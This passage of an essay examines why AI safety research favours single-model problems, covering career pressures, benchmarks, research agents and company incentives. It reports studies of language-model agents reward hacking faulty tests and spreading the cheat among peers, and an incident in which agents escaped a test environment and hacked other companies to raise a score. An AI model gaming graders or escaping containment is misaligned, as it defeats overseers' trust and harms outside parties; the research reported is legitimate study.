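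These ratings are some evidence against the view that academic careers are the main obstacle. Worries about careers ranked last, and worries about publication ranked nearly as low. Technical researchers, who presumably depend most on machine-learning conferences, rated both slightly below average.

Career pressure can cause what researchers describe as a lack of time. One interviewee described a colleague who was running large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work brings a good result. The same interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, whereas another interviewee had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000. Suppose a student has three years and needs three papers. Three benchmark papers at four months each take one year, and three human studies at 15 months each take almost four. The student would naturally blame a lack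 of time for not doing the human studies, even though time is short only because the student needs three papers.

An average can also hide strong pressure on a minority. Four interviewees, all students, described mentors or institutions that opposed research with people or saw little value in it. One had an adviser who cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, and planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Another avoided human studies partly out of fear that theoretical colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. If the survey's 27 students had rated career worries 2 on average and everyone else 0.5, the overall average would still be about 0.93. The study does not report ratings by career stage, so this is only one possibility. The survey would also miss people who left the field because of such pressure.

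The results also give some support to the judgement explanation. Bo and colleagues asked researchers to rate how useful various methods would be for four risks, then compared the ratings for methods with and without human participants. Researchers who studied AI in its social setting favoured the methods with participants by an estimated 0.74 points for a severe, current risk. The advantage was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers saw almost no difference (0.09 points) for a severe future risk such as human extinction. Many of them may therefore run computational experiments because they don't expect studies with people to reveal more. However, their training could have shaped that belief, and they also collaborated less across disciplines than the other researchers.

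### Publishing without a conference

Many AI safety researchers don't need conference papers, so conference pressure matters less to them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers at non-profits and companies often post their results online instead. Some use preprint servers, where papers appear before peer review. Others use LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people worried about AI, or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for avoiding conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

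There is little sign that researchers who bypass conference reviewers work on noticeably different problems. Arb Research's review covered forum posts as well as papers, and multi-agent work was still a small part of what it found. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Conferences could still have an indirect influence, since many safety researchers learned what a good project looks like during a machine-learning degree, and some of the others will want academic jobs later.

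Structural arguments have also often found an audience on forums. Christiano's essay on how AI could fail, Dai's post on legible problems and Douglas's list of projects appeared online without conference review. A forum post needs no experiment and has no page limit, and readers can respond the same day. The history team could publish its comparison much more easily on a forum than at NeurIPS.

But forums are selective too. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This rewards people who write about questions members already find interesting, in a style they recognise. Reviewers at NeurIPS don't see authors' names, so a political scientist unknown in AI safety might get a fairer hearing there. Personal connections also matter in hiring.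 Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for Dovetail, a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

Training programmes probably steer newcomers towards particular topics more than forums do. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer. Fellows work on projects their mentors can supervise, so a programme whose mentors mostly study single models will mostly train people to do the same. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in 2024 that academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students need advisers, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed its popularity on the views of grantmakers and of the leaders of the AI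 company Anthropic. Hendrycks has long criticised this research, so his account is one side of a dispute, but the incentive he describes is unrelated to conferences.

A training project also has to produce, within a few months, something that will help the fellow get a job. Many of the structural projects on Douglas's list are short enough, but the fellow would find it harder to show an employer how much progress they made.

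## Benchmarks as the measure of progress

In machine learning, the usual way to show an employer or a reviewer how much progress a project made is a score on a benchmark, a standard test that different teams can run on different models. The house-selling experiment has every part that a benchmark needs:

- a set of inputs (the conversations that the team kept out of training);
- a model under test (the seller);
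- a scoring rule (belief misalignment);
- a number that other teams can compare with their own (the trained seller's score).

Another team could run a newer model on the same conversations and know within days whether it did better.

The test also has to be about the right difficulty, because a test that all models pass or all models fail can't distinguish between them. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but may manage in one or two years, and thinks most benchmark developers do the same. Even an important problem is a poor candidate for a benchmark if nobody expects visible progress on it that soon.

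### Measuring concentrated power

Structural problems can have a scoring rule too. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, to measure how concentrated a market is. If four AI developers each have 25% of a market, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one grows to 70% and the other three shrink to 10% each, it rises to 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. Anyone with the market shares can check the sum and compare it with last year's figure.

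The house-selling team can train its seller in two ways, keep everything else the same and score both versions. A researcher studying the AI industry can't run such a test, because there is only one industry and nobody can rerun the past five years with a different merger law. Ten years of records give only ten yearly readings, each closely tied to the one before. Comparing countries adds limited evidence, because the same few developers sell to many of them.

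The inputs are also open to dispute. Someone worried about concentrated power could reasonably choose chatbot subscriptions, advanced chips or computing power, and each would give a different index.

The outcome the researcher fears could happen even when the index is very low. A market of a hundred firms with 1% each has an index of 100, and an economist would call it highly competitive. If AI systems managed all hundred firms and did their lobbying, people could still have lost most of their influence.

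Combining several indicators might help, but the result can depend on how the researcher weights them. Suppose an index of human influence averages two scores out of 100, one for workers' share of national income and one for how closely laws follow public opinion. The income score falls from 60 to 50 while the law score rises from 40 to 48. The index falls from 50 to 49 if the two scores are weighted equally, but rises from 48 to 48.8 if income gets 40% of the weight and laws get 60%. Combined scores for single models have the same weakness, but a developer can change the model and test each part again.

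### What safety evaluations cover

Evaluation papers test what models can or will do. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 183 entries for them under 12 headings. Similar headings are grouped below.

| What the papers test | Entries |
|---|---|
| Attacks on current models and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | 57 |
| General capability and the ability to work alone | 52 |
| Deception, scheming, hidden abilities and hidden messages | 34 |
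| Other properties, such as honesty, flattery and resistance to shutdown | 20 |
| Models' awareness of themselves and their situation | 11 |
| Knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction | 6 |
| Ability to copy themselves | 3 |

No heading is about groups of agents, competition between developers or human influence, though there may still have been papers on these topics. Research on hidden messages is relevant to whether models could collude, and Arb Research lists work on multiple AIs, which may include some tests, in another part of its review. The review also leaves out policy, where some measures of human influence might appear. But these corrections would have to be very large to change the overall picture.

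METR's best-known benchmark is similar. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A computer could score every task, which limited how open-ended the tasks could be, and no task involved other autonomous agents. METR thought that coordinating or competing with other agents would probably make tasks harder. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more generally that mechanical pass-or-fail scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

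### Whether the scores measure safety

A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that it measures what its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Different tests of the same property should agree, and they should agree less with tests of other properties. For example, five honesty tests that rank models in the same order do well on the first check. If a mathematics exam also ranks the models in that order, the honesty tests may be measuring general ability instead.

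In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied a three-step version of the second check to safety benchmarks. They were worried that companies could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as logic, mathematics and medicine.
2. They found the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
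3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers used to test alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with the amount of computation used in training. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had a high correlation, according to a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*.

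A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, because some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. But a researcher who raises such a score may have produced only an improvement that would have come with the next model anyway. The companion post advises working on problems that scale won't solve. Competition between developers is plausibly one of them, since a stronger model gives its owner's rivals more reason to hurry.

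Those correlations describe older models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues also warned that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from research on machine learning and language processing. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, not just those for safety, and it misses many that companies release without peer review.

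These weaknesses undermine the argument that the field is right to prioritise single-system research because its measures are valid and those of structural research aren't. An index of human influence might fail a validity check, but so would many published benchmarks. The more dependable advantage of a single-system benchmark is that a second team can run it and get a comparable number. Researchers can also earn credit for creating the benchmark. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where Ren and colleagues published their paper.

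### Benchmarks for groups of agents

A benchmark can test a group of agents instead of a single model. A well-known example is Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021. Researchers train agents in small game worlds, then put them among agents they did not meet in training. In one game, players earn rewards by eating apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. The score is the average reward per agent in the group under test. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, which involved things like sharing resources and returning favours.

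Melting Pot's scores are as easy to compare as those of single-system benchmarks. A high score isn't always a good sign for safety, since a group could in principle earn it by exploiting the agents around it, but single-system benchmarks have validity problems too.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a newer example with language models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, recording the plan for each experiment before collecting the data. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

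In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work before submitting their own. The share that cheated depended heavily on what they found there.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
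| A teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Being in a team had little to do with the 33% in the second row. When Vaid gave single agents the one-sentence note about acceptance, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. Without these comparisons, a researcher could easily have attributed the note's effect to the team.

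Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. The habit did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

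A reviewer could judge these experiments about as easily as the house-selling one. They also don't seem to need a large team, since Vaid is the paper's only author.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misalignment, and the rise from 7% to 94% supports that. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A developer could probably reproduce much of the effect by showing one agent a prepared record, which is close to an ordinary single-system test with a longer prompt.

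The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In this setting, a company could avoid the problem by using a different model, so the problem would not count as structural under Google DeepMind's strict definition. Choosing a model may be harder in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

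Some research on groups of agents is harder to turn into a score. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures to prove, along with a message board and a shared library, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026). Within an hour, some agents had found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread. Others audited the false proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts and filed complaints. The researchers recommended institutions for groups of agents, such as penalties that grow with repeated offences. A case study like this can show what might happen, but not how often a boycott would form or how well it would work.

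Both studies are about cheating in groups, but Vaid's fits a benchmark much better. If benchmarks pull researchers at all, they probably pull them towards sharply specified problems in general. The new funding call for multi-agent research follows the same pattern.

That makes it harder to explain why multi-agent tests were so rare in 2025. One reason may be timing. Companies began to use large groups of language-model agents widely only in 2026, so there was less to test before then. But Melting Pot had offered a sharply specified multi-agent problem since 2021, so a preference for clear specifications can't explain why so few safety researchers took up problems like that. Their training might explain it, or a belief that a single misaligned model is the greater danger.

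### Benchmarks as a guard against empty arguments

Ren and colleagues defend measurement by showing how little researchers can settle by argument alone. One argument they give for working on alignment is that it concerns what an AI aims at, and is therefore separate from how capable the AI is. One argument they give against is that people prefer competent answers, so training a model to satisfy their preferences mostly makes it more capable. Both sound reasonable, but the correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench is evidence for the second.

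But that evidence is about MT-Bench and doesn't settle whether alignment is a separate problem. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, writing that if dangerous alignment failures persist as models improve, current benchmarks fail to capture them. Someone who believes in such failures could take the result as a reason to build a better test. The measurement still advanced the debate by showing that people could no longer cite a rising MT-Bench score as progress on safety without further argument.

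Measurements can also contradict what a researcher expected. Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. The label mattered a great deal, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so Vaid considered a second explanation, that the record showed agents a method that worked. Evidence rarely contradicts an essay on gradual disempowerment so clearly. If Norway doesn't fit, the writer can add that strong institutions delay the process, and no particular number of extra years of Norwegian democracy would prove the writer wrong.

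This is a good argument for testable predictions, but researchers can make those without a benchmark. Preregistration gives some of the same protection, and the history team could use it too. It would work less well for them than for Vaid, because they already know how most of their cases ended. They could get around this by recording their prediction and then asking someone else to choose countries they haven't studied.

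### How AI research agents change the cost of a project

Researchers now hand a growing share of their work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

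Agents will probably help most where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a program can easily supply one if it can tell whether code runs or a sum is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

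OpenAI's figures don't follow this pattern neatly. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, although much of that code should be easy to test. They did better on communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than on building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Perhaps people are more willing to accept a rough summary than rough code.

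Even if agents succeed equally often at both kinds of work, the cost of checking them can make a large difference. Suppose an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. If the checks are accurate, the average cost of one good result is

(a + c) / p.

Whenever checking costs more for one project than for another, cheaper attempts increase the ratio between their costs per good result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt costs $50 and 46% succeed. If a program checks an attempt at the house-selling experiment for $1, a good result costs about $111. If a historian needs $500 worth of time to check an attempt at the Norway case, a good result costs about $1,196, or 11 times as much. If the price of an attempt falls to $5, the figures become about $13 and $1,098, and the historical result costs 84 times as much.

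The earlier model of how a researcher divides their time shows how this could affect project choice. Suppose a researcher initially thinks an hour of either kind of work does equal good. Agents then double what the researcher achieves in an hour of single-system work, but add only 20% to an hour of structural work. A is now 1.2 and B is 2, so structural work falls from 50% of the researcher's time to 26%, even if grants and jobs favour neither kind. This shift would fit the judgement explanation, because single-system work has become more productive for this researcher. Incentives could add to the shift if employers hire whoever has the most results.

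Agents could also push researchers away from legible problems. If agents can run most of a sharply specified experiment, it needs fewer human hours, and people may do more good by working on questions that agents handle badly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, but the company's researchers rarely used them for high-level planning. Someone still has to choose the problem, and could choose a structural one. OpenAI's reports measure how much agents help with research, not whether researchers have changed topics because of them.

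Much depends on how quickly AI improves at work that is hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Some of the tasks require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

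The models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". If models learn to judge arguments as reliably as experts do, the $500 check in the example could become much cheaper, and structural research would be at less of a disadvantage. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

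Benchmarks for single models are becoming more expensive to build. Developers often measure how hard each task is by timing skilled people on it, and harder tasks take longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A small academic team can't afford that, though an AI company can.

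## What AI companies reward in their safety researchers

AI companies can offer safety researchers influence over the design of the most capable models before their release, which universities and most non-profits can't. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini, who looks for security flaws in machine-learning systems, chose a job at Anthropic over starting a non-profit or applying for a university post. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) gives that influence as the most important reason for the choice. Researchers who accept such jobs usually give up some freedom to choose their projects.

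### How an employer narrows the choice

The narrowing starts with hiring. The house-selling team could show an AI company a working model and a test score, but the history team would have to look for a rarer job in policy or economics. Hiring also affects what companies publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that impressive interpretability research helps a company recruit, because technical candidates can recognise its quality. The people it attracts are then likely to want to do more interpretability.

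New employees join a team with an assigned area of work. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic in 2025, including ones for interpretability, control, and the model's character and welfare. Only one, Societal Impacts, has a name that refers to effects on society. None of the seven groups listed for Google DeepMind has such a name, though Arb Research left out policy work.

Computing budgets matter too. Teams working on Google DeepMind's Gemini products get more resources than its research teams, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation. A shortage of computing power hurts the house-selling team, which has to train models, much more than the history team, which needs archives. It probably hurts someone simulating a market of a thousand agents most. Tight budgets could therefore discourage multi-agent experiments, but they are a poor explanation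 for the lack of historical and conceptual work.

A company can also put a successful method into its next product. Training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. A product manager would have less reason to adopt the house-selling team's method, since the trained seller misled buyers less but also scored lower at selling. The history team has nothing to put into a model.

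This pressure also affects choices within single-system research. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes work in which researchers give up on completely reverse-engineering a model and instead use simple tools with "immediate, measurable impact". Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a case for this approach in 2025. One former research scientist at the company told Sifted they left partly because they doubted fundamental projects like theirs would survive the push towards products.

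Finally, the company decides whether researchers can publish a paper. The earlier model of how researchers divide their time shows how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher thinks structural and single-system work do equal good if published and none otherwise. The company approves 90% of papers on model behaviour and 50% of papers on how AI companies gain power. A is then 0.5 and B is 0.9, so structural work falls from 50% of the researcher's time to about 24%. These approval rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. Even a list of rejected papers would miss most of the effect, because researchers who expect a refusal don't write the paper.

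Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described much weaker control over researchers. Arb Research quotes him as saying "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". That may be true of senior people whom rivals would gladly hire, but it is less likely to be true of someone in their first year on a team with a deadline.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 technical papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. All were about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. The team checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They then put each paper into the best-fitting of 11 categories.

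For every category, they also considered three reasons a company might do the research: to comply with regulation, to make its products more useful, or to improve its reputation with customers, recruits or the public.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Incentives for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | Strong: chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Mixed: it attracts recruits, but commercial benefits are indirect |
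| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Strong: customers can use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Strong: governments increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Weak: restrictions could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Strong: products become more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Weak: any benefit is distant |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Moderate: it helps with privacy law |
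| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Weak: results could alarm the public or invite regulation |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame is hard to assign |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% | Unclear: few effects either way |

The labels "strong", "mixed" and so on condense several paragraphs of discussion for each area, and other readers might choose slightly different ones.

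Companies have less incentive to study failures that involve several companies' systems, because blame for them is harder to assign. If a chatbot threatens a user, it is clear which company made it, but if trading agents from five companies crash a market together, each company can blame the other four. A company therefore has less reputation to protect by preventing the crash, and regulators have more trouble writing a rule that makes someone responsible. Research on these failures may also require rivals to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise competition-law problems.

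Uncertainty about blame could therefore put companies off even a well-specified multi-agent experiment, which a preference for measurable results would not do.

The three incentives match the table only roughly. Companies published just three papers on honesty, although customers would benefit from it. Delaney and colleagues think some of this research was too theoretical to appeal to companies, and that companies may keep useful results to themselves. Companies also published many papers on interpretability, even though it has no direct commercial payoff. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this.

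The study left values out of its incentive analysis because it was unclear how a general wish to reduce risk would affect the choice of topics, and because companies might become more driven by profit. This was a reasonable simplification, but it means the study can't compare incentives with judgement.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is also too low. Their search missed the second version of the Melting Pot benchmark, which Google DeepMind employees had worked on, because its title contained none of the search terms. It also left out relevant papers whose first author was from elsewhere. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, though the team did not describe its work as safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests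 that senior people were more interested in the subject than their companies' publication records indicated.

The study did not cover work on the wider context in which AI operates, so it provides little evidence about whether the companies neglected concentrated power or gradual disempowerment.

### The prediction, two years later

Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted from their analysis that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and the removal of dangerous knowledge over the next few years. They did not expect incentives to improve much for model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety or safety by design, three other areas with few or no papers.

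The predicted growth in control and honesty research was visible by 2025. Anthropic had a control team, and one of Google DeepMind's groups also covered control. Anthropic published a test of how well monitors catch AI agents that attempt sabotage and a comparison of techniques for making models honest and detecting their lies.

The three pessimistic predictions were less accurate. Arb Research's review lists 38 titles under the three companies' own headings for 2025. The list is selective and includes blog posts and policy documents, so its proportions are not comparable with those of the 80 papers, but it can still show whether a kind of work existed.

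The prediction looks wrong for model organisms. Anthropic's honesty comparison used a varied set of dishonest models, so it is also model-organism research. OpenAI published a paper and a companion post on models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad examples in one narrow area. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue with model organisms against its own incentives because its researchers pioneered them, but OpenAI's work is harder to explain that way.

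Perhaps researchers at both companies thought the experiments were important enough to outweigh the risk of bad publicity. That would be evidence that judgement, rather than incentives, guided their choice. But the incentive analysis may instead have underestimated how useful the experiments are to the companies. A company that learns how a small amount of bad data damages a model can avoid selling a damaged one. The growth of model organism research is evidence against this account of company incentives, and somewhat weaker evidence against incentive explanations in general. It also did nothing to close the gap, because model organisms are a very clear example of a single-system problem.

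**Multi-agent safety.** None of the 38 titles is mainly about interactions between AI systems, though in some of the work one model monitors another. The prediction held for 2025, as far as this list can show. In 2026 Google DeepMind published its experiment in which 100 agents spread and policed cheating, and helped fund the multi-agent call for outside researchers.

Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built agents, but thought that blame might remain difficult to assign. The two projects from 2026 fit those expectations quite well. Google DeepMind controlled all the agents in its own experiment, so nobody else could share the blame if they misbehaved. The call is about agents with different owners, where blame is unclear, and outsiders do that research.

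Two projects from one company can't establish a pattern. The timing also fits the judgement explanation, because groups of agents became more dangerous and more valuable as a product at the same time. And Google DeepMind had studied multi-agent games for years, so it already employed people who could do the work.

**Safety by design** means finding ways to build AI that are safer from the start than today's neural networks, for example by proving mathematically that a system's risk stays below some limit. None of the 38 titles clearly belongs to it. The prediction seems to have held, but company incentives may have had little to do with it. *Whose Safety?*, which covers the whole field, found that agent foundations, a branch of this research that tries to define ideas like agency precisely, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. (The 2020 percentages fit a total of 34 papers,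 so 17.6% may be only six.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no product to sell, had long promoted agent foundations but moved away from it because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time.

For model organisms and safety by design, the comparison ends in 2025. A proper test would repeat the original search with the same categories and add the authors and titles it missed. Even then, a correct prediction would not by itself favour the incentive explanation, because someone who expected researchers to follow their own judgement might have predicted the same thing. The failed predictions are more informative because they show where a list of corporate motives was not enough to predict the research.

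### Research on AI in use

Delaney and colleagues studied work on making a model safe before its release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to research interest after release. They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025 from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six US universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

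They then searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) dealt with these subjects, compared with 217 university papers (6%). The rates in the following table are the study's counts divided by each group's total output, which was 1,527 papers for companies and 3,578 for universities.

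| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Misinformation and spam | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
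| Copyright | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Relative to their size, companies published about twice as often as universities on accuracy and about a third as often on misinformation. One would expect this difference if usefulness and reputation guide company research, since a more accurate chatbot is a better product, while a paper on how a chatbot spreads falsehoods mostly brings bad publicity.

The other rows don't fit so well. Companies have reasons to avoid publishing on copyright, because authors and publishers are suing them, and on audits that might embarrass them. Yet they published on both about as often as universities did. The numbers are tiny, and keyword matching doesn't separate frank papers from self-serving ones. Still, if company incentives were the main cause of the neglect, universities should have done much better than 6%.

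Strauss and colleagues point out that universities face a different obstacle, a lack of data. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, and outside researchers see little more than news reports and a few released sets of conversations. Companies may lack the motive to study AI in use, but better academic incentives would not give universities the data to do it instead.

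Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on both commercial motives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the view that the model itself is the source of danger and that unlikely but catastrophic futures should take priority. Someone who shares that outlook would call it a considered judgement, so the study's explanation includes judgement as well as incentives.

Research on deployed AI also overlaps only partly with research on structural problems. A flattering chatbot is a single-system problem even when millions of people use it, while the effect on an election when every party relies on such chatbots is structural. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them, and a year later *Brainrot* still called addiction and the loss of skills overlooked risks.

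### Company work on society, and the employees' letter

AI companies do employ people to study structural questions. Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI and led its policy research. In that time, Brundage's teams published on language models' effects on society, the regulation of advanced AI and the governance of computing power. OpenAI later hired a chief economist, and its economists have studied how people use ChatGPT. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two recent publications from Anthropic, one on how employment is changing inside the company and one on two scenarios for global AI leadership in 2028.

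A company is arguably the best place to study some of these subjects. Anthropic can see which of its jobs change when its staff get a new model, whereas an outside economist would have to wait for official statistics. The history team might also find colleagues there if it were willing to study present-day software engineers instead of the British aristocracy.

These examples show that companies pay for more than single-system research. How much they pay for other research is harder to estimate, because headcounts of technical staff leave out the people who do it. A company might also welcome research on how its customers save time more readily than research on whether the company has become too powerful.

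Employees have also publicly raised a structural problem. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures.

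A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident made OpenAI pause its training, and that Altman then said the world might need to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. The misbehaving agents were a problem for OpenAI's engineers, but no company could solve the problem of slowing down without losing ground to rivals on its own, so the signatories turned to a government.

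The letter's more than a thousand signatures are strong evidence that AI companies hire some people who think about competition, but they are ambiguous evidence about incentives. Signing took little time and probably carried little risk, since the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI itself endorsed the letter's aim, in a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Many signatories were also probably not safety researchers, since they came from across the companies.

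If the safety researchers who signed the letter then went back to studying single models, the letter is one more sign of the gap. It would be evidence against the incentive explanation if many of them moved to research on pacing while their employers still rewarded single-model work. Some pacing research would be technical and fairly well specified, such as working out how one country could check how much computing power another is using to train AI.

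### Researchers who left

Several researchers who left AI companies have said that limits on their work were among their reasons. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of how employers affect project choice, but they come only from people who were unhappy enough to leave and felt secure talking about it.

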